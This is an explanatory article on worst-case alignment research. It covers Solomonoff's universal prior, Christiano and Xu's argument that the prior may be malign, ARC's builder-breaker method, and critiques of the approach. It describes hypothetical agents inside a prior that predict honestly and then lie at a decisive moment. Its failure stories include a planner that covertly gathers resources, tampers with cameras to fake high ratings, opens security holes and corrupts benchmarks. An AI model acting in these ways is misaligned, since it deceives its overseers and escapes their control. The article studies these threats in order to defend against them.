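# Worst-case alignment research and the malign universal prior

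## The universal prior and why it might be malign

Worst-case alignment research is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what their developers intend. Researchers take a proposed training method and look for a plausible story in which it produces a dangerous system. If anyone finds one, they change or drop the method, even if nobody has observed the failure. The approach owes most to Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback, and to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit he founded.

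One of these stories starts from an idealised method of prediction that no computer could run. The method gives every possible explanation of the data some weight in advance, with more for shorter explanations. Christiano argued in 2016 that much of the weight may go to explanations that contain intelligent agents with aims of their own. Such agents would predict correctly as long as that gained them influence, then lie when lying would help them most. The steps of the argument are fairly precise and rest on some standard theory about learning.

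### Priors and updating

A prior is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any data. Suppose a device prints 0s and 1s, and a learner considers two hypotheses: the device flips a fair coin for each symbol, or it always prints 1. The learner starts out 99% sure of the coin, and then the device prints ten 1s. That run had a probability of 1 in 1,024 under the coin hypothesis and was certain under the other. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the data, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The coin's weight falls from 99% to about 9%, and the learner now gives a probability of about 96% to the next symbol being 1.

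Each 1 halves the weight of the coin hypothesis relative to its rival, which is a loss of one bit. A head start of 99 to 1 is worth between six and seven bits, so the coin hypothesis has lost its lead by the seventh symbol.

Bayes' rule does not explain where the 99% came from. On what Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls the "Bayesian establishment view", rationality requires coherent updating but leaves the choice of prior open, and any prior will suit some circumstances and fail in others. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that would suit every pattern a computer could generate.

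### Solomonoff's prior

Take a universal Turing machine U, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, and write every program as a string of bits. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the standard definition, which in words and symbols is:

P(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over every program p whose output on U begins with x

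Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program p in bits. Since 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of producing p by flipping a fair coin for each bit, P(x) is the chance that a random program prints something beginning with x. A ten-bit program contributes 1/1,024 to the sum, and each further bit halves the contribution. The probability that a 1 comes after x is P(x1)/P(x), where x1 is x with a 1 added. Calculating this ratio is equivalent to Bayesian updating, in which every program that has already printed a wrong symbol is discarded and the rest keep their relative weights.

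The prior weights programs only by length, so a short program that runs for longer than the age of the universe before it prints anything has the same weight as an equally short one that prints at once. A program's length depends on the choice of U, much as the length of ordinary code depends on the programming language. Any universal machine can simulate any other using a fixed translation program, so two versions of the prior differ by at most a constant factor. But Sterkenburg points out that for a given sequence, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as one likes.

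Nobody can compute P exactly. Following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, Sterkenburg gives a simple proof that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol that the predictor gave a probability of a half or less. The sequence is computable, and the predictor never learns it.

What recommends the prior in spite of this is universality. For every computable prior Q there is a constant c, greater than zero, such that for every string x

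P(x) ≥ c · Q(x)

P(x) is at least c · Q(x) because P is equivalent to a weighted mixture that includes all computable priors. This makes c · Q(x) one of the terms that add up to P(x), and none of the other terms is negative. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the constant c as 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the program that makes U imitate Q.

Taking logarithms turns the inequality into a limit on errors. A predictor's loss is one bit when it gave probability 1/2 to the symbol that occurred, two bits for 1/4, and about twenty for one in a million. On any sequence of any length, P's total loss exceeds Q's by at most ℓ bits. If a 1,000-bit program generates the data exactly, the corresponding Q has zero loss, so P's total loss is at most 1,000 bits. P loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 1,000 times,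 even over an endless sequence. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* recounts that Solomonoff proved a related bound, on squared errors, 14 years after proposing the theory.

The limit applies to total error, though, and does not restrict when the errors occur. A learner might make nearly all its errors in the first hour and almost none afterwards. It might also predict well for a year and then be confidently wrong one afternoon, since giving the truth a one-in-a-million chance uses up only 20 of the 1,000 bits. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) proves strong bounds on total error but describes the bounds on particular predictions as weak. It gives a better bound for data that are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every case comes from the same source and none depends on the others. For such data, the bound on the expected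 error of the nth prediction shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Camera feeds and stock market histories are not IID, so this bound does not cover them.

Approximating the prior weakens the guarantee further. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a learned predictor can match the universal mixture almost perfectly on average and still do very badly in a particular environment, with a total error that grows exponentially in the environment's complexity. The construction alters predictions only after histories to which the mixture assigns very low probability, so the average hardly changes. In an environment where those histories are certain to occur, every altered prediction adds to the error. The result doesn't involve any agents, malicious or otherwise.

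### Christiano's argument

In the 2016 blog post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano considered which programs would dominate the universal prior if someone used it for something important. In his example, an AI system records the bits from a camera, conditions the prior on them, and uses the resulting predictions to make decisions worth a lot of money. The intended hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and outputs what the camera sees. Christiano suspected that a different kind of program would outweigh it. Mark Xu later filled in the steps of the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Not everyone accepts them, and *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) reports that the argument never made sense.

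Xu gives the analogy of a Python dialect in which every letter of code must be typed ten times. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write nearly any program in this dialect is to type exec the long way once and put an ordinary Python program inside the quotation marks. If the dialect had a security feature that ordinary Python lacks, almost none of its shortest programs would have it. Similarly, the shortest way to predict a camera in our universe might run through another, simpler universe.

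That is possible only if short programs can contain universes with agents in them. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, produces very complex behaviour from a tiny rule. Hobbyists have written it in 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu guesses that 8 bytes would be enough for a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life, and 2 more for a rule that reads out a cell. The total comes to perhaps 16 bytes, which Xu widens to a range of 10 to 1,000. The figure for the starting pattern is the weakest part of the estimate, and Xu disclaims any expertise. But the universal prior doesn't penalize running time, so the program can run for as long as evolution needs, and Christiano expects that agents, once they appear, will spread until they control most of their universe.

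Some of these agents might want to influence whoever uses the prior. If they work out their own physics and find that it is simple, they can infer that a short program generates their universe, and so that their actions affect the predictions of anyone, in any universe, who relies on the universal prior. Steering those predictions would give them power in places they could not otherwise reach. In Xu's most striking case, someone uses the prior to decide what program to write and run next, and the agents get that person to write a program that brings them into existence. The argument does not require most civilisations to try this. Christiano notes that if a civilisation makes the attempt with a probability of 1 in 1,000, that adds only 10 bits to the description.

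The agents also need an output channel. A program that simulates a universe has to include a rule for which events to print. The agents cannot see that rule, but they can work out which rules would be simplest and arrange matter so that many of them would pick up their message. In the Game of Life, they might take control of the cells near the starting pattern, which can be specified briefly. A camera on Earth takes a much longer description, because the program has to locate the planet, then the device, then the way the device encodes light as bits. This makes the intended hypothesis longer, and the agents' channel only has to be simpler to specify than the camera.

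The next step, the "anthropic update", accounts for most of the agents' advantage over the intended hypothesis. The agents have nothing to gain where nobody uses the prior for an important decision, so they can ignore those cases. They simulate other universes, find the places where somebody feeds data to a universal prior and acts on the result, and concentrate on versions of the prior under which their own universe has an especially short program. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in 1,000 is important enough. The agents can then put all their effort into predicting a very small set of sequences. The intended hypothesis, however, has to single out one camera from everything in a universe, and the camera is no easier to describe just because somebody depends on it.

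From then on the agents reproduce the camera's data faithfully, and their program keeps its full weight through every update. Eventually a large decision depends on a prediction that the user cannot check before acting, and the agents falsify it. Their program loses most or all of its weight once the true data arrives, but by then the user has acted. Universality does not prevent this, because it allows hundreds or thousands of bits of total error, and one confident error uses only a few dozen. Xu explains that the lie does not make the program longer either, because the program specifies a universe whose agents decide when to lie, so it needs no separate instruction to lie at a certain step.

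A consequentialist hypothesis is a program that makes its predictions through an agent that chooses outputs for their effects. A prior is malign if such hypotheses, whose agents have their own aims, get enough weight to steer important predictions.

### A worked example

All the bit counts in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the comparison works.

| Part of the description | Intended hypothesis | Consequentialist hypothesis |
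|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of a universe | 400 | 60 |
| Rule for reading out bits | 600 | 40 |
| Agents decide to try (about 1 chance in 1,000) | – | 10 |
| Agents pick our camera as their target | – | 850 |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 |

Suppose the agents choose a target at random among the sequences that feed into important decisions, in proportion to each sequence's weight in the prior. Suppose also that these sequences together hold one part in 2^150 of the prior's weight. Restricting the choice to them makes each one 2^150 times as likely. Specifying our camera therefore takes 850 bits instead of the 1,000 it takes in the full prior, and this 150-bit reduction is the anthropic update.

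The consequentialist hypothesis is 40 bits shorter. Each bit is a factor of two, so the odds in its favour are 2^40 to 1, or about a trillion to one. Both hypotheses match the camera's record perfectly up to the important prediction, so earlier data doesn't change the odds, and the user gets the agents' answer when that prediction comes.

A modest change in the inputs reverses the outcome. If the anthropic update saves 100 bits instead of 150, the consequentialist hypothesis takes 1,010 bits and the intended one is favored by 1,024 to 1. The agents win only if the update saves more than the bits needed to specify their universe, their channel and their decision to try, which total 110 here. Xu's two guesses about the anthropic update multiply out to a saving of 30 to 40 bits, but a 16-byte universe alone takes 128. On this accounting, the rest of the saving has to come from the difficulty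 of picking out a camera from everything else in a universe. That saving could well be large, since hardly anything in a universe is an input to an important decision. But nobody has measured it, and it is disputed whether a program without agents could make the same selection in as few bits.

### Neural networks, distribution shift and supervision

Xu allows that the argument might not matter in practice, since nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but adds that Christiano applies roughly the same reasoning to neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, billions or more in some large systems. Training gradually changes these numbers so that the network's outputs on a set of examples get closer to the desired ones. Usually many different settings of the numbers would fit the examples equally well but give different outputs on new cases. The network's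 architecture and the training procedure determine which setting training reaches, and this implicit tendency towards some settings over others is the network's prior. Christiano says in *Better priors as a safety problem* that this prior is "wrong", and that it makes networks need more data and generalise in ways people would not endorse. The claim that it is also malign needs a separate argument.

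A network trained to spot pneumonia in X-rays from a single hospital might learn to detect the disease, or it might learn to detect a small mark left by the portable scanner that the hospital always uses for its sickest patients. Both networks could score equally well. As long as new patients come from the same hospital in the same way, the cases are IID, and a test on images kept out of training gives a fair estimate of average accuracy. At another hospital with different scanners, the network that detects the disease still works, but the one that detects the mark fails. Machine-learning researchers call such a change between training and use a distribution shift. A consequentialist hypothesis would be an extreme version of the network that detects the mark, because the agents inside it would seek out exactly those cases that the user could not test.

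Testing is harder still when the person grading the answers cannot tell which are right. Amplification and debate are two methods for that situation. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to AI assistants and combines the replies. Developers then train a new assistant to produce the combined answer directly, and the person uses it to take on harder questions. In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the system that convinces the judge. Proponents hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, which would let the judge settle questions too hard to answer alone. Both methods are meant to give developers better answers to train on, but how the trained network behaves on questions that nobody has judged still depends on its prior.

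## What the worst-case standard asks of an alignment scheme

Under the rule Christiano set out in *My research methodology* (2021), a failure doesn't have to be likely to count against a training scheme. The malign-prior argument is therefore relevant even though it depends on guesses about short programs and on a saving in bits that nobody has measured. A researcher who cared only about likely failures could put the argument aside until there was better evidence.

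Under the worst-case standard, Christiano rejects an algorithm if he can tell any plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment or is uncompetitive. He calls an AI system egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. A system that merely gives poor advice or misunderstands what somebody wanted does not meet that definition.

Christiano judges competitiveness against an unaligned benchmark, a training method that developers might use if they ignored alignment. An aligned system has to be about as capable as the one the benchmark would produce, and about as cheap. Without this condition, a scheme could pass by producing a system too weak to hurt anyone. Christiano notes that an argument on paper might show only that alignment raises the cost by a bounded factor, and that a factor of 1.01 would be very different from a factor of 101.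 In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, he said he was really scared of a world where aligned systems could not compete economically with unaligned ones. He added that some other researchers expect developers to accept a system that is a little slower or dumber, since nobody wants to destroy the world.

Few engineering goals can be met in the worst case. In the comments under *My research methodology*, Christiano says that if someone asked for a bridge that stands up even in the worst case, his gut reaction would be "why would that be possible?" But if a malicious file could make an unzipping program log the user's keystrokes and send them to a stranger, he would blame the code, and he would expect good code to prevent this whatever the facts about compression. He sees egregious misalignment as the same kind of failure. One commenter objected to his calling it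 a "strange" failure when nobody can yet write down a design that avoids it, and warned that newcomers would underestimate the problem. Christiano changed the wording but still held the intuition.

### Proposing, attacking and repairing

Christiano keeps a list of candidate algorithms and a list of stories about how they fail. If a family of algorithms has no known failure story, he looks for one that would defeat the whole family. If he can't find one, he makes the algorithm more concrete so that it is easier to attack. The best outcome is a precise algorithm that still has no known failure story, and the next step is to build it and see how it works in practice.

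He expects that more often all the current algorithms will look doomed. He then treats the failure stories as design problems and tries to think of an algorithm that handles the situations they describe. When he has no new ideas, he adds detail to the stories to see whether they contradict themselves or something known about the world. One story was about imitative generalization, a proposal to search for background knowledge that people can understand and use to predict data. The story required a computer to simulate in full detail a world containing that same computer. That is impossible, so he dropped the story, though a less extreme version survived.

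He may also add an assumption about the world and discard every story that violates it. His example comes from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If the people split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then each group can expect to finish with the same share as the AI, and people as a whole would keep their 99%. A researcher who accepts this can ignore stories in which people have aligned systems just as capable as the unaligned ones and lose most of their influence anyway.

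If every algorithm has a failure story, Christiano tries to combine the stories into one argument for why alignment could be impossible, ideally about a simple situation where egregious misalignment looks inevitable. He calls this a second "victory condition", since it might help identify which extra facts about the world any workable approach would need. A commenter sketched roughly this kind of argument. Suppose a scheme trains helper models to check other models, but no possible model is both capable enough to help and simple enough for people to trust unaided. Then at some point the developers will train a dangerous helper with nothing to check it. The commenter compares this to the path from the first mammal to humans, on which evolution apparently never produced a creature that met both conditions. The comparison makes the supposition conceivable, which is enough for a failure story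 but well short of an impossibility result.

### A planner that fakes good results

Christiano illustrates the loop with a simple way of training an AI from human feedback. The AI observes the world through cameras and acts through motors. Developers train one model to predict what the cameras will show after a sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict the ratings. When the AI is in use, it searches for a plan whose predicted video would get a high rating.

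In the failure story, the predictive model comes to understand the world better than the people rating its videos. Some plans gain influence over the world in ways the model can predict but no human would notice or understand. With enough influence, the AI can tamper with the cameras and feed them a convincing fiction. This fiction can look much better than anything that could really happen, so the search selects a plan to covertly gather resources and stage the fiction.

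Suppose people would rate the best achievable future 80 and a well-made fake 99, and that one plan in a billion leads to the fake. A plan picked at random would almost never lead to the fake. But the AI picks the plan with the highest predicted rating, so it will choose one that leads to the fake if its search finds one, and a more powerful search is more likely to do so.

Nobody can describe a plan that is beyond human understanding, so one commenter retold the story with dim goblins as the developers and an AI as clever as an ordinary person. The goblins, who lose track of objects that go out of sight for a few minutes, reward the AI for videos of assembled furniture. The AI learns to turn off its cameras, drag in finished furniture from the office next door and turn the cameras back on. The goblins conclude that the AI can create furniture by magic, and they set it to work on the furniture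 disappearances next door.

Christiano thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and said it might take a long time to appear. His conclusion that human feedback alone cannot handle the worst plausible case did not depend on that estimate. He based it on seeing no contradiction between the story and anything he knew about the world.

To test the conclusion, Christiano suggests adding detail to the story. Perhaps the AI edits some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole nobody can recognise, then sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Perhaps its job was to design a computing cluster, and it corrupts the benchmarks developers use to measure the cluster's performance. If every attempt to fill in the details led to a contradiction, he would have a reason to drop the story. As it stands, the story is a reason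 to repair the scheme, and an obvious repair is to give the human raters AI assistants that point out consequences they missed. That leads to amplification and debate, for which he has another failure story.

### Builder and breaker

ARC turned the loop into a game for two roles. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, used it to look for a way of training a model to report what it knows. A round goes as follows:

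1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail.
3. The builder says what kind of model the strategy should produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes a bad model that the strategy could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the scenario is implausible, and can ask the breaker for more details in order to look for inconsistencies.

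If the builder wins the argument, the breaker looks for another test case, and if the breaker wins, the builder needs another strategy. The game ends with either a strategy that appears to work on paper or a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of, which weakens the intuition that the problem is solvable.

In the report's main test case, a model predicts events using a Bayes net, a network of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the ones that point to it. According to the report, real AI systems probably won't work so neatly, but a Bayes net is a plausible way to reason about some things some of the time, and the case is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. The worst-case standard therefore requires the strategy to succeed if a model did work this way, "regardless of how likely that is".

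The burden of proof therefore falls on the builder. In the opening round, the model the builder hopes for and the bad model the breaker describes give identical answers on all the training data, and it isn't obvious which one training would find. Christiano and colleagues treat that uncertainty as enough reason to look for a better strategy or an argument that training will avoid the bad model.

To win, the breaker must show that the model gives an unambiguously wrong answer even though it has the information to answer correctly, so borderline cases don't count. Either player can leave steps vague, as mathematicians do with routine parts of a proof, if they could make those steps precise on request. A counterexample that fails when someone tries to make it precise is a sign that the players trusted their intuitions too far.

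### How plausible is plausible enough?

In the comments on *My research methodology*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo placed the standard on a five-step scale.

| Level | When the researcher is satisfied |
|---|---|
| Naive | There is a story about how the scheme works |
| Typical-case | After a hard search for failures, failure does not seem the most likely outcome |
| Worst-case | After a hard search, nobody can think of a plausible failure |
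| Ordinary paranoia | After a hard search, nobody can think of a logically and physically possible failure |
| Security mindset | As above, and there is also an explicit argument for safety, from fairly concrete premises that each seem highly likely |

Kokotajlo expected many AI labs to stop at the first level and the more careful ones to stop at the second. The meaning of this middle level depends on how "plausible" is defined. If almost anything counts as plausible, the level becomes ordinary paranoia, and if the definition is strict, it moves closer to typical-case thinking.

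Christiano replied that he doesn't see worst-case thinking and ordinary paranoia as very different, and that nobody needs to draw a firm line between them. As work continues, the most plausible remaining failure should get less and less plausible, until it is obviously out of the question. He regards the security mindset as the same method with a later stopping point. A researcher who has searched long enough without finding a failure story can ask why there seem to be none, and try to write an argument that none can exist.

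The alignment researcher Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is compelling enough to abandon an algorithm. By about 2016, critics of amplification had pointed out that people who speak only one language could hardly supervise a translation by breaking it into smaller questions. Shah thought essentially the same objection had later led Christiano to switch algorithms, and wanted to know what had changed. Christiano answered that for him "a story is basically plausible until proven implausible", which makes the bar for a failure story very low. He also said that amplification had probably always had failure stories, but that until mid-2017 he had believed something like it might work without too many big changes.

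This history suggests that the standard gives researchers less guidance than it seems to. A failure story shows that an algorithm is not yet a solution, but not whether to repair the algorithm or replace it, and Christiano says there is no clear distinction between the two. He also spent part of those years on applied work, which he gives as one reason his views changed slowly.

Shah also worried that one failure story fits every scheme. In that story, the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere else, and it does something terrible when that circumstance arises. Christiano accepts this as a starting point but asks what exactly the model learned, why it did well in training, and why it would kill people in the new circumstance. He keeps adding detail until the story breaks down or he is convinced that the remaining gaps could be filled. He can't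 specify a billion parameters one by one, so he has to choose where to stop, and he agrees that this choice involves discretion. Shah liked the general method but didn't expect to be able to reproduce Christiano's judgement. Two careful people could apply the method to the same scheme and disagree about whether it passes.

In the interview with Filan, Christiano says that for a story he writes rough pseudocode for what the neural network might be computing, often with question marks where details are missing, and describes a simple imaginary world in which that code performs well. He also makes an assumption about gradient descent, the usual training procedure, that is consistent with what researchers know, such as that training finds the simplest program that fits the data. He is "pretty lax" about realism at this stage. He reasons that if there is a simple algorithm that never produces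 a murderous AI, it should also work in simple and unrealistic cases, which are the easiest to think about.

Koen Holtman, who designs safety interlocks for AI agents, commented that alignment researchers are much too reluctant to add assumptions. His interlocks work unless the agent's predictive model wrongly predicts that tearing out the interlocks will leave them untouched and also produce more paperclips. Holtman proposed assuming that the risk of this mistake is very low and supporting the assumption with experiments, which is ordinary engineering practice. Under the worst-case standard, however, a low probability does not by itself answer a failure story, and a researcher who accepted enough such assumptions would be back to working on the typical case.

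### Comparisons with algorithms and cryptography

Computer scientists routinely judge algorithms by their worst case. Quicksort, a popular sorting method, picks one item from a list, divides the others into smaller and larger ones, and repeats this on each part. On 1,000 items in random order, it makes about 11,000 comparisons on average. If it always picks the first item and the list is already sorted, each division puts all the remaining items on one side, and it makes 499,500 comparisons. A guarantee that covers the worst list covers every other list, so we don't need to know which lists the algorithm will receive.

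Christiano works in a similar way, starting with a vague hard case and making it more exact when necessary. But no one can write out a whole world the way a theorist can write out a list and count the comparisons. Christiano concedes that this gives the theorist better grounds for deciding what counts as a hard case, but he considers it mostly a difference of degree, since theorists rarely write out their examples in full either.

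One commenter identified the loop as a version of a technique for generating computer programs automatically, known as counterexample-guided synthesis. The goal is to establish a statement of this form:

there is an x such that, for every y, P(x, y)

Here x is an alignment scheme, y is a plausible world, and P(x, y) means that scheme x is safe in world y. Because it is hard to consider every y at once, researchers propose an x and look for a single y in which it fails. They add that y to a list and look for a new x that is safe in every world on the list, repeating the process until some x has no counterexample. In programming, the search for y is sometimes a calculation that can prove no counterexamples remain. In alignment, people search by trying to think of failure stories, and when they run out of ideas there may still be a failure they haven't imagined. Christiano doesn't think this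 distinction will matter until someone has an algorithm with no known failure story, which in 2021 he thought was a long way off.

Christiano finds a closer precedent in the early days of modern cryptography. Before cryptographers had exact definitions, he suggests, they worked by telling stories about how someone could learn something about a secret. These stories gradually led to formal notions such as semantic security, which roughly means that an eavesdropper with limited computing power learns nothing about a message from its encrypted form except perhaps its length. Christiano hopes that "plausible failure story" is an early, imprecise version of a definition that researchers will eventually be able to state.

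Wei Dai, a computer engineer who made an early proposal for digital money, asked why the comparison with cryptography did not make Christiano much more pessimistic, since systems with security proofs have turned out to be insecure. Christiano replied that a theorist can usually describe the attacks that such a proof doesn't cover, and that practical systems are weak mainly because people don't care enough about security to deal with those attacks. He allowed that concrete cases of subtle, surprising errors might change his mind. He also questioned whether the two fields face the same kind of opponent, since an eavesdropper exists whatever the cryptographer does, whereas alignment is more about not creating an adversary.

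### Reasons for the standard, and its odds

Christiano admits that the standard is a much higher bar than working in practice and may be impossible to meet, but he argues that the research could still be easier in some ways. Thinking of one story in which an algorithm fails is often quicker than finding out how it behaves, and according to Christiano and colleagues, researchers can examine many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement and test one. They can also work with simple, extreme cases. An algorithm that survives a very wide range of imagined failures also has a good chance of working on future systems that nobody can yet describe. ARC's researchers feared that a method suited to human-level AI might break down soon after AI reached that level, before anyone had time to develop another.

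Christiano agrees with the objection that no real network will do anything as tidy as deducing facts from a list of axioms, but he expects capable networks to include steps that resemble logical deduction or Bayesian updating, among much else. He knows of no alignment scheme that works because a model is messy, so he doubts that a scheme that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complicated reasoning. He thinks it more likely that a scheme would work on simple reasoning and fail on complicated reasoning, which one commenter gave as a main worry about toy cases. Simple cases are therefore more useful for ruling out schemes than for showing that they work. Christiano does not expect a proof of safety. At best he foresees some convincing arguments, several years of failed attempts to find a failure story, and far more spending on applied work than on theory.

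In 2021 Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that looks as if it works, meaning that nobody can tell a plausible story about how it would fail. This is an estimate of research success, not of the chance of an AI catastrophe. He based it largely on a "soup of optimistic intuitions", including the observation that researchers in theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or find a clear reason why they can't. For the narrower problem of eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues report his odds as perhaps 50% that a worst-case solution exists and 25% for major progress within a year.

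He told Filan that he would pretty much know by the end of 2022 whether the theoretical work was going nowhere. Many colleagues expected him to spend years making no progress and then give up. They included researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are very pessimistic about aligning anything like current deep learning, and more optimistic people at AI companies who trust experiments.

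### Different reasons for assuming the worst

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argued in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021) that researchers conflate several reasons for such thinking. One reason is that sometimes an opponent is looking for the worst outcome. If ten clever people inspect the plans of a misaligned AI that is smarter than they are, the AI will probably find a harmful plan that they miss, even if most possible plans are harmless. The planner that fakes camera footage is similarly dangerous because it searches for whatever will fool the people rating it.

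Training is different because, as Shlegeris puts it, "SGD isn't trying to kill you" (SGD is stochastic gradient descent). If half of the models that training might produce are aligned, the developers have an even chance of getting an aligned one. A rare misaligned model matters only in proportion to how likely training is to produce it. Shlegeris admitted to having confused the two situations until the day before writing the post.

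A researcher might also assume the worst to get a general solution. The inventors of public-key cryptography assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, though usually nobody is listening. A method that is secure under that assumption is also secure under milder ones. This reason comes closest to the ones Christiano gives. Shlegeris also mentions choosing problems where extra work makes the most difference, and addressing a hundred unlikely dangers because their combined risk is significant.

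The right answer to "that's far-fetched" depends on why someone is considering the worst case. Someone who expects an opponent should reply that the opponent will look for far-fetched actions. Someone who thinks most possible models are bad should defend that claim about frequencies. Someone who wants a general solution can agree that the case is unlikely and work on it anyway. Shlegeris credits Mary Phuong with reducing all this to two questions: when to believe that things will go badly, and when to focus on the cases where they do.

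A method general enough to handle the worst case may not be possible. In a comment on Shlegeris's post, a machine-learning researcher argued that good predictions in the worst case are impossible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of prediction beats any other when averaged over every possible pattern in the data. Another commenter answered that low regret is still a reasonable goal, where regret is how much worse a learner does than some standard of comparison. The universal prior's limit on total loss is a guarantee of this kind. Christiano's requirement that aligned systems be competitive is also relative, since they need only keep up with the unaligned benchmark. The requirement that they never turn on their developers is absolute, and the second commenter left open whether it is feasible. The machine-learning researcher expected most worst-case assumptions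 to make problems impossible to solve, and had more faith in assumptions based on experiments.

### The malign prior as one hard case

Christiano's standard does not depend on the malign-prior argument. Neither the three failure stories in *My research methodology* nor the Bayes-net test case involves a malign prior. In the human-feedback story, the predictions are accurate, and the harm comes from searching for plans that look good on camera. In a malign-prior story, the predictions are false at the decisive moment because training has selected a model containing an agent.

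Solving one of these problems would not solve the other. If human raters could detect every faked video, the planner would gain nothing by tampering with the cameras, but a malign predictor could still show the raters a false future and lead them to approve a disastrous plan. Removing malign hypotheses from the prior would prevent deliberately false predictions, but the planner could still use the predictions to work out how to fake what the cameras show.

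Phuong's two questions also have separate answers here. Whether to believe in the danger depends on how much weight the deceptive hypotheses really have. In the invented camera example, a modest change to one guess reversed the answer. Under the worst-case standard, a builder who thinks the danger is unlikely still needs an argument that rules it out, an explicit assumption that the prior is not malign, or a scheme that works even if it is.

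## From malign induction to the claim that neural networks use the wrong prior

In *Better priors as a safety problem* (2020), Christiano turned the malign-prior argument into a design problem. He cites his 2016 argument as one reason he thinks a network's prior is an alignment issue, and he points to a new algorithm as his best guess at a remedy.

A poor prior is not obviously a safety problem. It makes neural networks need more data, but Christiano grants that if networks are the approach that works, people will build both aligned and unaligned AI systems from them, and the poor prior might slow both equally. For the prior to matter for safety, he needed a reason to think that it either hurts aligned systems more or produces unaligned ones.

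### Direct and indirect explanations

A belief about the world can appear in a universal prior directly, as a program that computes its predictions. It can also appear indirectly, through a program that is itself a prior and gives weight to further hypotheses, including that belief. Christiano's example is a clumsy programming language in which every character must be typed ten times, the same device as Xu's Python dialect.

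Suppose the best explanation of some data takes 200 characters in an ordinary language, and an interpreter for that language takes 60. Both are ten times as long in the clumsy language, so writing the explanation directly takes 2,000 characters. But a program can instead start with the interpreter, which takes 600 characters, and then give the explanation in ordinary code, which takes 200, for a total of 800. If each character counts for just one bit, the indirect program has 2^1,200 times the weight of the direct one. With this interpreter, the indirect program is shorter for any explanation that takes at least 67 characters in the ordinary language.

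The clumsy language still gives a universal prior, so its predictions will catch up with enough data. But with limited data, the constant in the universality guarantee matters a great deal. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that this constant becomes large when the comparison is with a specialised method that exploits background information.

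Nobody would choose the clumsy language, so the example matters only if sensible languages have a similar defect. Christiano thinks they do, because picking a program at random is a poor prior even in a good language. An intelligent agent that knew nothing about its world could still reason its way to a better prior. It could start from "I think, therefore I am" and discard every hypothesis that doesn't explain the agent's existence or that makes its choices irrelevant. That rules out the overwhelming majority of programs and leaves much more probability for the real world.

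This is a more general form of the anthropic update from the 2016 argument. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a 2025 post by a former sceptic, attributes the update to the fact that Solomonoff induction does not build in the assumption that a predictor is computing it. The universal prior treats the data as if it could just as well come from the inside of a star or a random dust cloud. We know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of it, and an agent can use that knowledge from the start.

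The condition for the indirect route to win is

ℓ(A) < D − I

Here ℓ(A) is the length of the program that specifies the inner prior A, D is the length of the best direct explanation, and I is the length of the best explanation in A's terms. In the clumsy language, 600 is less than 2,000 − 200, so the indirect explanation is much shorter than the direct one.

In the comments on the 2025 post, two readers disagreed about how often this happens. One argued that a general predictor running a particular program is almost never the shortest way to write that program. The other replied that a description of a moderately complex world can easily be longer than many kinds of predictor. But the inner predictor also has to shorten the explanation by more than its own length, and the reply doesn't establish that.

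The second reader made a better point about computing time. A limit on running time would usually exclude any program that simulates our universe, because the simulation takes so much computation. A search among the remaining programs might well find an efficient method of induction, which would be an indirect explanation. The first reader answered that most science outside particle physics consists of approximations that need little computation, so a time limit need not exclude ordinary scientific hypotheses.

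### Does a better prior have to be an agent?

The interpreter in the example has no aims, but Christiano next claims that the simplest good priors will be goal-directed, meaning they will be trying to produce good predictions. Much of the argument depends on this claim, because a prior that isn't trying to do anything can't decide to stop predicting well.

There is good evidence that training can produce an inner prior. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simple prediction tasks. In one task, each sequence consisted of balls drawn from one of a fixed set of urns, and the network had to predict the next ball. Networks trained on few urns behaved like a predictor whose prior covers only those urns, while networks trained on many behaved like one whose prior covers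 every urn that the process generating the training urns could have produced. With an intermediate number of urns, networks behaved as if they had the broad prior early in training and the narrow one later.

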